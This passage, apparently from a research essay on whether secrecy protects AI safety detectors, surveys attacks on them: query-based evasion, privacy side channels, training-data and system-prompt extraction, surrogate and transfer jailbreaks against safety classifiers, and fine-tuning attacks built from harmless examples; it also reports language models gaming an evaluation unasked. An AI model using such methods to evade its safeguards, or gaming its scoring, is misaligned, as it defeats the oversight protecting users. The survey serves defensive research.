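The attacker sends random inputs and collects those that the sketch classifies as large. These tend to line up slightly more than average with the directions the sketch measures. Combining many of them reveals one such direction almost exactly, and the attacker then looks for the next. Once the attacker knows nearly all the measured directions, they can build inputs that avoid them. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the sketch. The attack works even if the program that answers has unlimited computing power, so cryptography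 doesn't prevent it. Neither does differential privacy if the sketch has to keep giving correct answers.

*The Cost of Compression* (Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) presents an attack that needs far fewer queries and closely resembles the leaderboard attack. The attacker adds up the random inputs that got one answer and subtracts those that got the other. Standard methods of estimating length fail after a number of queries proportional to the sketch's size. Adding noise raises that number to roughly the square of the size, but an attack with about that many queries works against any method of answering. Either many answers are wrong, or the attacker ends up with an input that defeats the best possible estimator for the attack's queries. In the paper's experiments, estimators with less noise were more accurate at first but built up errors faster.

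In *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had found the same improvement, from the size to its square, for a sketch that picks out the largest entries in a list.

An embedding model also compresses its input, so this work suggests that attackers could find changes to an upload that the invented detector misses. Squaring 512 gives about 260,000 queries. But the theorems don't cover embedding models, which aren't linear. Ahmadian and colleagues only suggest that a similar build-up of small, aligned changes might partly explain why image classifiers are easy to fool.

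### A repair that moves the secret into a key

A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a list. It always recognizes items on the list but sometimes accepts others by mistake, say 1% of the time. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) gives the example of an email service that stores its list of trusted senders this way. A spammer can open accounts, see which ones get through, and use the pattern to predict many more addresses the filter will wrongly accept. Researchers found a complete repair for this problem.

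They fix this by scrambling every address with a secret key before it reaches the filter. Standard encryption works for this. The spammer can still choose addresses, but what reaches the filter looks random, so earlier answers don't help predict later ones. The only extra memory needed is for storing the key, and the scrambling hardly slows the filter down.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows or chose every item on the list. Only the key has to stay secret. It meets Carlini and colleagues' two conditions well, because the provider can replace it and rebuild the filter, and queries reveal nothing useful about it. The 1% error rate remains, so a spammer who opens 100 accounts will still get about one through by luck.

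A provider could use this repair for a detector that looks for exact copies of known harmful files. It doesn't work for a detector that looks for similar inputs. Scrambling turns nearly identical texts into unrelated strings, so the detector would no longer recognize a harmful example after someone changed a comma.

A provider with a large reference set may use a fast approximate search for similar examples instead of checking every one, which adds new weaknesses. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) showed that an attacker who adapts to the answers can find an input on which a popular search method fails, exponentially faster than by trying random inputs. If a detector relies on such a search to match inputs against known harmful examples, this failure could let a close copy through. *Adversarially Robust Approximate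 Furthest Neighbor* (2026) gives a similar attack on a search for the most distant item, which some anomaly detectors use.

*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) repairs the shortcut so that the search keeps finding items that are close enough. The repair works even if the attacker knows the whole dataset, as long as the algorithm's random choices stay private. It does not hide the dataset, and if anything, more reliable answers make the geometric attack easier.

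### Which results apply to safety detectors?

The geometric attack applies to any detector that compares distances, within the limits described above. The results about averages are harder to apply to detectors because they use a different definition of success. Work on leaderboards and data analysis aims to give accurate answers about the distribution while hiding the quirks of the sample. For a detector, accurate answers about the distribution are already a leak, so an attacker could still learn how to blend in even if the reference set had perfect differential privacy.

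The Ladder and the reusable holdout also depend on being able to leave some questions unanswered. Competitors using the Ladder can accept hearing only about new records, and analysts using the reusable holdout can wait for fresh data when the budget runs out. But a detector has to pass or block every upload, and a customer whose upload never reaches training can tell that it was blocked. Neither remedy can therefore be applied to a detector's verdicts without big changes. Limiting queries or banning accounts is more practical.

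The traffic detector of Liu and colleagues comes closest to a leaderboard, because each verdict is a yes-or-no answer about an average over hidden data. But each verdict requires a batch of 1,500 queries, so an attacker would need 600,000 queries to get 400 answers, and the quirks of a large pool are of little use to an attacker anyway.

Calibration data leaks much less than reference data because it affects the invented detector's verdicts only through the threshold. An attacker who can compute scores can find the threshold with about 20 uploads, using the same halving method, and further uploads reveal nothing more about the calibration data.

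The leaderboard results apply most directly to the provider's own engineers. The false positive guarantee assumes that the provider chose a scoring method before looking at the calibration scores. If engineers try 400 variants of the detector and keep the ones that raise the fewest alarms on the same calibration set, they are unintentionally doing roughly what Blum and Hardt's attacker does. The real false positive rate may then be well above 5%. AI agents that tune software could make this more common. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that language models searching for better programs exploited the evaluation they were scored on without being asked to.

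The remedies work well here because the provider both asks the questions and answers them, so it can accept approximate answers or stop asking. It could use the reusable holdout while comparing variants. A simpler solution is to set aside a second calibration set and use it only once, after development, to choose the final threshold. This follows the advice in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) to rank contestants only on examples for which nobody has seen a score.

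## How else can the private data leak?

An attacker who learns from a detector's verdicts has to send it many uploads. Private data can also leak through other parts of the provider's system, models trained on the data, and the people who handle it. Some of these leaks reveal exact examples. Others only confirm that the set includes an example the attacker already has (membership), or show what kind of data is in the set.

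### Filters that tie one example to another

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studies how private data can leak through the components around a model, such as filters on its training data and its answers. These filters often treat one example differently because another is present, so an attacker who supplies one can learn about the other. The paper calls this a privacy side channel.

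The clearest case is deduplication, which removes repeated examples before training. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain photo of a cat is in a private training set, and can add a copy of it labeled "truck." If the original is in the set, a filter that deletes every copy removes both. If it isn't, the mislabeled copy stays and the model learns to call the photo a truck. The attacker can then find out which happened by asking the model what the photo shows.

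With one planted copy per photo, this attack identified 98% of the photos that were in the set while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of those that weren't. A standard membership attack identified 2.7%. The new attack identified only 41% when the filter kept one copy at random.

Attacking filters that also remove near-duplicates is more complicated. The filter in the experiments removed images whose cosine similarity to another image was 0.9 or more. Debenedetti and colleagues planted eight altered copies, each with a similarity of about 0.9 to the target but about 0.9², or 0.81, to one another. The filter keeps all eight if the target is absent, but only about one if it is present. This attack identified 90% of the photos, again with 0.01% false alarms.

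A fine-tuning service could leak private data through the same channel if it mixed its own safety examples into a customer's data and then removed duplicates. A customer who guessed one of the safety examples could confirm the guess by including it in their data. If the filter deleted every copy, this would also remove the safety example from training.

Defenses against attackers can also leak private data. Some detectors store queries from all customers and reject new ones that are too similar, so that nobody can hide an attack by spreading it over several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues sent such a detector 1,000 images that other users had already submitted and 1,000 that they hadn't. From the rejections, they could correctly tell whether each image had been submitted before. Keeping a separate history for each customer would stop this leak, but attackers could then avoid detection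 by using several accounts.

Filters on a model's answers can reveal even more. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has a filter that blocks suggestions matching its training data. If Copilot produces a piece of code with the filter on, that code probably wasn't in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on successive changes to a popular code library. Copilot could produce all the code they tested from after October 2021, which suggests that GitHub last collected training data around then. The code itself was already public, so the leak was limited to this date and whether particular pieces of code were probably in the training data.

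They then simulated a more damaging case by adding a filter to a public language model. The filter blocked 1,000 secret cryptographic keys that the model had never seen. By testing one possible continuation after another, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries per key. A provider that blocked any output matching its reference set, in order to protect that set, could expose exact examples in the same way.

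Debenedetti and colleagues generally assume that the attacker knows which filters a system uses and how they work, though the Copilot attack worked without knowledge of the filter's details. They wanted to separate the privacy a system really provides from "privacy-through-obscurity," which lasts only while the system's configuration stays secret, probably not for long. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if its design is public.

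Removing the filters would close these channels, but the paper still recommends deduplication, because models are much more likely to memorize repeated examples.

### Data used only for comparison

A provider might think its reference set is safe because no model ever trains on it. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *Curation Leaks*, tested this assumption for a related use of private data, choosing which public examples to train on. One common method gives each public image x a score based on its most similar private image t:

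$$s(x) = \max_{t \in T} \cos(\varphi(x), \varphi(t))$$

This is almost the invented detector's rule, with the highest similarity in place of the shortest distance.

If someone publishes the scores, an attacker with a list of candidates can work out which ones are in the private set T. Suppose a public image scored 0.83. A candidate whose similarity to it is exactly 0.83 probably produced the score, while one with a similarity of 0.91 can't be in the set, because it would have raised the score to at least 0.91. Repeating this over millions of public images gives strong evidence. With 1,000 private images, the best attack identified 98.4% of members at a 1% false alarm rate.

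Publishing only the list of chosen images, without the scores, still leaked private data. The attack recovered every private image that was the nearest match for at least one public image. It couldn't detect the rest, whose share ranged from 34% in one collection of everyday photos to 98% in a collection of medical images.

Some private information reached even models trained only on the public images the method chose. Wahdany and colleagues planted public images that the method would choose only if a particular private image was present. In a test with 100 private satellite images, they identified up to 21.4% of the members of the private set at a 1% false alarm rate. They first checked that a model picks up a detectable signal from a few planted images, and then counted how often the method chose them instead of training a model for every trial.

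Averaging over the private data gave much better protection when the set was large, but not when it was small. Deleting the most exposed images didn't stop the leak, because others became exposed in their place.

All these attacks reveal whether a given example is in the private data, so the attacker must already have candidate examples to test. A provider can avoid this route by using its reference set only for the detector and never to choose data that it releases or trains on.

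### Models trained on the data

When a provider does train a model on private examples, the model may reproduce them. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied the data that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or solve math problems. To be able to check their results, they chose models whose developers had published this data.

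Researchers gave OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and let it continue the text. Developers usually add this formatting in the later stages of training, so the model associates it with the data from those stages. The researchers collected a million outputs and compared them with the 939,000 examples from one of those stages.

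The result depended heavily on how Barbero and colleagues measured a match. The usual string-matching method counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and requires a similarity of at least 0.9. By that standard, almost none of 100,000 sampled outputs matched. But in one case, the model had reproduced a training question and its worked solution, changing only the wrong answers in the multiple-choice list. The edit-based similarity was only 0.70, while the embedding similarity was 0.99. Using embeddings with a threshold of 0.95, they found a much higher rate of matches, and they conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts by at least a factor of ten.

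A close embedding match doesn't prove that the model copied a particular example, because many math exercises resemble one another. That matters less to an attacker who only needs similar data. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one trained on the original data. The extracted data was a good substitute for most of the purposes they tested. The model trained on it scored 60.5% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.2% for the other model, and 78.5% on grade-school math, compared with 73.8%. It did much worse on following instructions, scoring 50.3% compared with 66.2%.

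They also recovered some training questions word for word from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of teaching the model to imitate text. This surprised them because the method doesn't directly train the model to repeat the questions.

The attack as described doesn't work on closed models, because their providers control the formatting. But people have extracted other training data from closed models. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered over 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for about $200. They confirmed each one by matching at least 50 consecutive tokens to text in a nine-terabyte collection of public web data. Their attack was specific to that version of ChatGPT.

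In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover copyrighted books from four closed models, using ordinary paid access and the opening words of each book. The table shows their results for the first *Harry Potter* book, from experiments in August and September 2025.

| Model | Attempts needed to get past refusals | Share of the book recovered |
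|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. Popular books are probably much easier to extract than a private safety dataset, because many copies and quotations appear online. The researchers also knew how each book began and had the full text to check against. An attacker seeking private safety examples would have neither, and might not be able to tell a real example from a plausible one the model made up.

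These studies are good evidence that closed models can reveal exact training text, but none shows anyone extracting a provider's private safety data from one. This kind of leak doesn't apply to the invented detector, which never trains on its reference set. It matters more for defenses such as SafeHold and Antibody, which train the customer's model on the provider's prompts and refusals, especially if the customer can download the trained model.

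### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy can limit leaks of individual examples, both from comparisons and from trained models. Formally, a method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example and every set S of possible outputs,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

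This limits membership inference. Ignoring δ, an attacker who wrongly names 1% of non-members as members can identify at most e^ε times 1% of members. That is 2.7% for ε = 1 and 20% for ε = 3, but there is no useful limit at ε = 10.

Weak privacy settings can still stop known attacks. When Wahdany and colleagues added noise to the similarities before taking the highest, their attack's success fell from 98.4% to 5.4% at ε = 100, and to 1.1% at ε = 10, about the same as guessing. But at those settings, the guarantee is too weak to rule out a better attack that identifies nearly every member.

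The differential privacy guarantee also covers only the step that adds the noise. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of one image, removed duplicates, and then trained a model with a method meant to guarantee ε = 1. They calculated from their attack's success that the real ε was at least 7.5. Adding or removing the target image changed whether deduplication removed the planted copies, so the training data differed by 256 examples instead of one. Skipping deduplication doesn't solve this, because differential privacy protects an example much less when the data contains many copies of it.

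For a detector that relies on single neighbors, the cost in accuracy could be severe. Suppose an upload should pass if a certain reference example is present and raise an alarm if it is absent. With ε = 1, the probability of passing in the first case can be at most e times the probability in the second. The detector must therefore be wrong in at least one of the two cases with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e} \approx 0.27$$

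or more. That is for one verdict. By the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so 500 verdicts at ε = 1 would have a total ε of 500.

Protecting averages requires much less noise. If each of 10,000 examples contributes a value between 0 and 1, changing one of them moves the average by at most 0.0001. A provider could answer 500 questions about such averages with a total ε of 1 by adding noise with an average size of 0.05 to each answer. But a defense based on averages, such as the traffic detector, gains little from hiding individual examples.

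Wahdany and colleagues leave a full study of how their noise affects the usefulness of the chosen data to future work.

### Secrets in a prompt

BackdoorAlign puts its secret prefix in the model's input, and other defenses could put private examples there. A contest at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine learning security tested how well such secrets stay hidden. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando et al., 2024) describes the results.

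Each defending team received a model whose system prompt contained a secret six-character string. The team could add instructions to the prompt, a filter written in ordinary code and a second model that checked the answers. The organizers rejected defenses that made the model much less useful, which left 44 defenses. Attacking teams then chatted with the defended models, using $20 of credit that the organizers gave each team.

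Attackers got past every defense at least once. Of 137,063 conversations, 5,461 (4%) revealed a secret, and 35 teams extracted at least one. The three winning defenses all used decoy secrets. Attackers noticed that the model kept giving the same false answers and told it to ignore them. Filters that searched the output for the secret failed when the model expressed it in another form.

The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are much weaker than current ones, so the 4% doesn't predict how often a current model would leak a secret. The more recent attack on DataSentinel suggests the problem still exists, although the model's output there went to the provider, not the attacker.

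This route can yield the exact secret, although 150 random tokens are probably harder to extract without errors than six characters. Differential privacy doesn't help, because a model can't use a prefix while behaving almost as if the prefix were absent. The reliable solution is to keep private data out of any prompt whose answer an attacker can see. The invented detector does this, because ordinary code compares the embeddings. BackdoorAlign has to put its prefix in the prompt, but its provider can at least use a different prefix for each customer, so that one leak doesn't expose all of them.

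### Data with a public origin

If a provider builds its reference set from public sources, an attacker may be able to rebuild it without access to the provider's systems. The Lookahead Defense, for example, uses public benchmark inputs and model-written responses. Lee and colleagues keep a text response if it contains typical refusal phrases, and the harmless version of an input only if the model responds to it differently. Someone with the same model could follow these steps and get a similar set, though the wording would vary if the model's answers include some randomness.

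Outsiders can't measure how much real providers' private sets overlap with public benchmarks unless the providers disclose their data. A provider could measure the overlap privately by searching public datasets for near-copies of its own examples. It should use embeddings as well as string matching, since Barbero and colleagues showed that string matching can miss many matches.

Drawing the private data from a public source mainly reveals its distribution, but it also helps membership attacks, which can only test whether a given example is in the set, by supplying examples to test. Suppose the provider drew 100 reference examples from a public pool of 10,000. An attack that identifies 98% of members with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 98 members and 99 non-members, so about half of the flagged examples would be wrong. With a 0.01% false alarm rate, it would flag 98 members and about one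 non-member, giving the attacker nearly the whole reference set.

Writing new examples would close this route but take more work. Paraphrasing public ones would help less, because a paraphrase usually has a similar embedding to the original.

### People and intrusions

The reference set can also leak through the people who collect it, read every example to check it, or maintain the system that uses it. Anyone who copies the file gets all the exact examples at once, and probably the threshold too. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it limits only what a system's outputs reveal.

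Two incidents in October 2026 show that AI companies face both insiders and intruders, although neither is known to have exposed a reference set.

In the first case, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that the device was built on a $13.99 circuit board and that people used the room to discuss unreleased research, products and work with governments. OpenAI's security team couldn't read the recordings because they were encrypted, so what the device captured isn't publicly known. In ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI says it had no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.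 The engineer pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November 2026.

A recording of a meeting about a detector could easily reveal its method, the source of its data and its threshold. The method and data source would be enough to start building a surrogate, though recording is an impractical way to copy 10,000 examples.

In the other incident, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists sales, human resources and IT systems among those reached. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details,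 but said the intrusion didn't expose model weights, source code or conversations with its models. It also said Cathedral overstated the risk.

In this case, a copy of the reference set attached to an internal message might have been accessible even if the set kept with the model's code was not.

Private data can also leak through contractors. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) described a report that members of a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model in limited testing. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. This let them use the model, which is different from having access to its weights or training data. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. But a contractor that labels or tests safety data may need the examples themselves, in which case its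 security matters as much as the provider's.

A provider can reduce the risk of a leak by giving fewer people the full reference set and sending each contractor only the part it needs. It can't eliminate the risk, because someone has to check that the set doesn't contain the poisoned examples it is supposed to catch, and anyone who sees the data could leak it.

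## Can an attack succeed without learning the private data?

An attacker with none of the provider's data can still develop an attack on a surrogate model. Such attacks often work on the real system too, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

### How an attack carries over from a surrogate

Attacks on image classifiers showed this early on. In 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes for classifiers that companies ran online, using only the labels the services returned. Many of the altered images that fooled a substitute also fooled the original. Several defenses of that period made a classifier's gradients useless to attackers, an approach researchers called gradient masking. The classifier's mistakes remained, and attackers could find them using a substitute with ordinary gradients.

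A surrogate only estimates the real scores, though. Suppose an attacker writes many variants of a harmful example for the invented detector. Their real scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the surrogate adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A variant that scores t on the surrogate then has an expected real score of

$$0.70 + \frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2 + 0.05^2}\,(t - 0.70)$$

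If t is 0.35, the variant's expected real score is 0.42 and it has only a 33% chance of passing, even though it looks safely below the threshold of 0.40. Its surrogate score was probably so low partly because of an error that happened to reduce it.

The attacker can compensate by searching longer. About one variant in 35,000 scores 0.25 or less on the surrogate, and a variant that scores 0.25 has a 91% chance of passing. With the real data, the attacker would need to try about 740 variants to find one certain to pass. Hiding the data therefore makes the search almost 50 times longer, but the attacker can still do all of it in private.

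### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A safety classifier is a separate model that flags or blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Anthropic uses safety classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how a written list of rules, the constitution, generates the training data:

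1. The developers list categories of harmful and harmless content. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A language model trained to answer without refusing writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Models translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also generate new attacks.
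4. The developers add ordinary harmless examples and fine-tune two language models on the result. One checks the user's input. The other checks the answer as it appears and stops it if the score gets too high.

The paper includes a complete set of rules for chemical weapons. It leaves out the training examples, the classifiers, and "certain details to preserve system security". The data used to set the thresholds for one version is public and came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much.

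An outsider could therefore write similar rules, generate similar examples and calibrate on the same conversations. This would roughly reproduce the distribution of the training data, but not the particular examples. Sharma and colleagues don't test how closely a surrogate classifier built this way would match the real ones.

The provider can replace generated data by editing the rules and rerunning the process, which is much easier than replacing a hand-checked reference set. But in both cases, an old attack may still work if the new data resembles the old.

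Anthropic has paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a given area. The table also includes the classifiers' 2026 successor.

| System tested | Effort | Target questions | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | 10 | None |
| Public trial, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | 8 | One |
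| 2026 successor | Over 1,700 hours | 8 | None |

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real service. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the public trial, but four participants later did. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and prompt injection, which don't require knowledge of the training examples.

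The trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would struggle to judge, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. But no participant had the training data, so the trial can't show how much faster someone with it would have succeeded.

### What the 2026 successor changed

The output classifier in the first version of Constitutional Classifiers evaluated answers without the questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this by getting the model to answer in terms that made sense only alongside the question. Their new classifier evaluates the question and answer together.

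The final system adds a probe, a simple formula that estimates harmfulness from the protected model's activations. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a trial run, the system refused 0.05% of production traffic.

In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish how much safer the new system is. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated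 tools and a lot of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compared how several classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. Two language models trained as classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with the larger of them, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. This suggests that a surrogate trained on similar data won't necessarily make the same mistakes as the original classifier, because mistakes also depend on what a classifier measures.

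A provider may gain more by hiding the model's weights than by hiding the training examples, because an outsider can train a text classifier on similar data but can't calculate the protected model's activations without its weights. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test whether attacks prepared on a surrogate work less well against the probe, so this is still a guess.

### An attack that saw only flags

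*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2026, reports an automated attack that succeeded against the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The attack saw only whether each input was flagged. It used about $330 and 660,000 queries against Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers and $210 and 800,000 queries against GPT-5's.

Keeping the training data private didn't prevent this. (Cunningham and colleagues' final system also guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it may not be the version that UK AISI attacked.)

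The $330 figure is not a reliable estimate of what a real attack would cost, because the researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans. Repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. If a provider had closed each account after 1,000 queries, the attack on Claude would have needed 660 accounts. Each query cost only a twentieth of a cent, so the number of queries is a much bigger obstacle than the money.

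Developing the attack also took months. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help from UK AISI, which withheld the code and some details. The work required is a barrier for casual attackers, but it would mostly disappear if someone released a working version. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed countermeasures, so the figures describe their earlier defenses.

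Despite this result, hiding the data may still have helped, because an attacker with the training examples might have succeeded with far fewer queries, and so with less risk of a ban.

### Did an $85 attack copy a filter?

An attacker could also try to build a surrogate from the service's own answers instead of gathering similar data. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate the safety behavior of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The open model wrote answers, the commercial system rated each one from zero to six, and training favored the highly rated ones. Yao and colleagues report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in fees.

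Yao and colleagues measured rule matching with multiple-choice questions about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. They didn't compare the copy's decisions with the filters' decisions on the same inputs, so they haven't shown that the copy learned which inputs the filters block, which would be a serious result.

High agreement on such questions can occur without any copying. If two models each choose the conventional answer 96% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on at least

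$$0.96 \times 0.96 \approx 0.92$$

of the questions. Llama's developers had already trained it to follow widely shared norms, so it may have agreed with the commercial systems from the start. Yao and colleagues don't give its score before training, which makes it impossible to say how much the $85 bought.

It is also unclear whether the copy learned from a filter. The ratings came from prompting the whole chat system to assess answers, which a model can do based on its own training, without a separate filter.

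The study also measures the average toxicity of the answers, and the copy's answers were often much more toxic than the original's. On jailbreak prompts, one open safety classifier gave ChatGPT's answers an average toxicity of 0.025 and the copy's 0.201, while GPT-4o scored them at 0.170 and 0.375. On prompt injections, GPT-4o rated the copy's answers less toxic than ChatGPT's, at 0.470 compared with 0.528. But similar averages wouldn't prove that the two make the same decisions, because two filters can each block half of a set of prompts and disagree about every one.

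A better test would send the same borderline inputs to the copy and the original, compare their verdicts, and check whether attacks prepared on the copy also get past the original. Without such a test, the study is decent evidence that someone with a small budget can learn roughly what a service allows, but weak evidence that anyone copied a filter.

### How well do attacks transfer?

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks carry over, using a defense they built. It protected an open model, Qwen3-14B, with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Both classifiers used the Gemma 2 model with written instructions and a few examples. The existing attacks the researchers tried had a 0% success rate against this defense on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests.

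Their own attack targets the classifiers and the model separately, then combines the results. They tried it with two levels of access:

| How the attacker prepared | Attack success rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Queried the target and saw which part blocked each attempt | 71% | 507 GPU-hours |
| Prepared on a stand-in defense, then attacked the target | 33% | 15 GPU-hours |

The stand-in used a different model with simpler instructions and no examples. The target had a few examples, which served as a small reference set, but the attack still transferred to it a third of the time. The attacker needed only about 40 queries to the target for each harmful request, which would be much harder to notice than hundreds of thousands.

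The 33% figure is probably too high for an attacker with no other access. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the most promising attacks by testing them on the target's individual classifiers. They say an attacker could in principle make the same selection by querying the whole system, but that would take more queries.

The transferred attack also wouldn't work against output classifiers that check an answer while the model is writing it, as Anthropic's do. McKenzie and colleagues tried to transfer a version suited to such classifiers and failed. So the partial transfer in their experiment doesn't imply that the attack would partly transfer to Constitutional Classifiers. The researchers found weaknesses in the defenses of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time, but that required access to the deployed systems.

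The difference between 71% and 33% mostly reflects the feedback that one attacker got from the target, along with the mismatch between the target and the stand-in. It doesn't measure the gain from secrecy, because neither attacker had the target's examples.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend fine-tuning safety classifiers on private data, because this would make them less similar to any stand-in an attacker could use. That seems right, though they didn't measure how much it would help. It should help most when the private data differs from what outsiders can collect or generate. If the data comes from a source outsiders can also use, the classifier will probably make mistakes similar to the stand-in's.

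### When each example really is harmless

In all of these attacks, the attacker looks for harmful material that a classifier mistakes for harmless. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, describe different attacks on fine-tuning services, in which every training example is harmless on its own, and so is every question and answer after training. The harmful information lies in a pattern across many examples. The attacker can collect suitable examples from the model itself before fine-tuning it.

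Better reference data doesn't solve this. Suppose each upload, taken alone, has the same distribution as an ordinary customer's uploads. Then for any detector that judges one upload at a time,

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{attacker's upload}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{ordinary upload})$$

The hypothetical detector flags 5% of an attacker's examples and 5% of an honest customer's, so either one would raise about 25 alarms by uploading 500 examples. The two rates would be equal even if the provider had a perfect reference set, and even if the attacker had a copy of it, so keeping the set secret gives the provider no advantage.

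Real attacks may not match ordinary uploads this exactly, but Davies and colleagues succeeded against OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also evaded a stronger monitoring system of their own, which had caught other fine-tuning attacks.

Their test used harmful multiple-choice questions, which is a significant limitation. Choosing one of a few options conveys only a few bits, while detailed instructions for something dangerous could take thousands. It may be much harder to hide that much information in variations between harmless answers. The argument also covers only defenses that judge examples one at a time, so looking at many uploads together might still reveal the pattern.

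### When does it help to hide the examples?

Hiding the particular examples adds little protection if the defense would produce nearly the same verdicts with another sample from the same source. In that case, the provider has to hide the distribution to gain much. Verdicts would probably be this similar for a large, typical reference set. This is less certain for a small set or one with unusual entries, because the defense may produce quite different verdicts with an attacker's substitute.

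In the earlier calculation, the surrogate's error had a standard deviation of 0.05, and a search through about 35,000 variants produced one with a 91% chance of passing. If the standard deviation were 0.10, the best variant from a search of the same size would have only a 41% chance.

The attacker could search for longer or make the example look even more ordinary, but this can weaken the attack. Cunningham and colleagues measured a similar effect for two jailbreaks that disguise requests and answers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. This large difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

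A less accurate surrogate also leads to more failed attempts. Suppose an attacker needs ten harmful examples to reach training and runs a separate search for each upload. If each upload has a 91% chance of passing, the attacker needs about 11 uploads and raises one alarm. At 41%, the attacker needs about 24 uploads and raises 14 alarms, while an honest customer who uploads 24 examples raises about one. Hiding the provider's data therefore makes the attacker much easier to notice. But if the provider only discards the flagged uploads and lets the customer keep trying, all ten harmful examples still reach training.

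## What protection does secrecy still give, and how can it be kept?

Secrecy protects best against attackers who get only a few tries. Suppose a customer needs to get ten harmful examples into training and will lose the account at the first alarm. If they have a copy of the reference set, they can check every draft in private, so all ten pass. With the better of the two surrogates in the earlier calculation, each draft has a 91% chance of passing, so all ten pass 39% of the time. With the worse one, each draft has a 41% chance, so all ten pass about once in 7,500 attempts.

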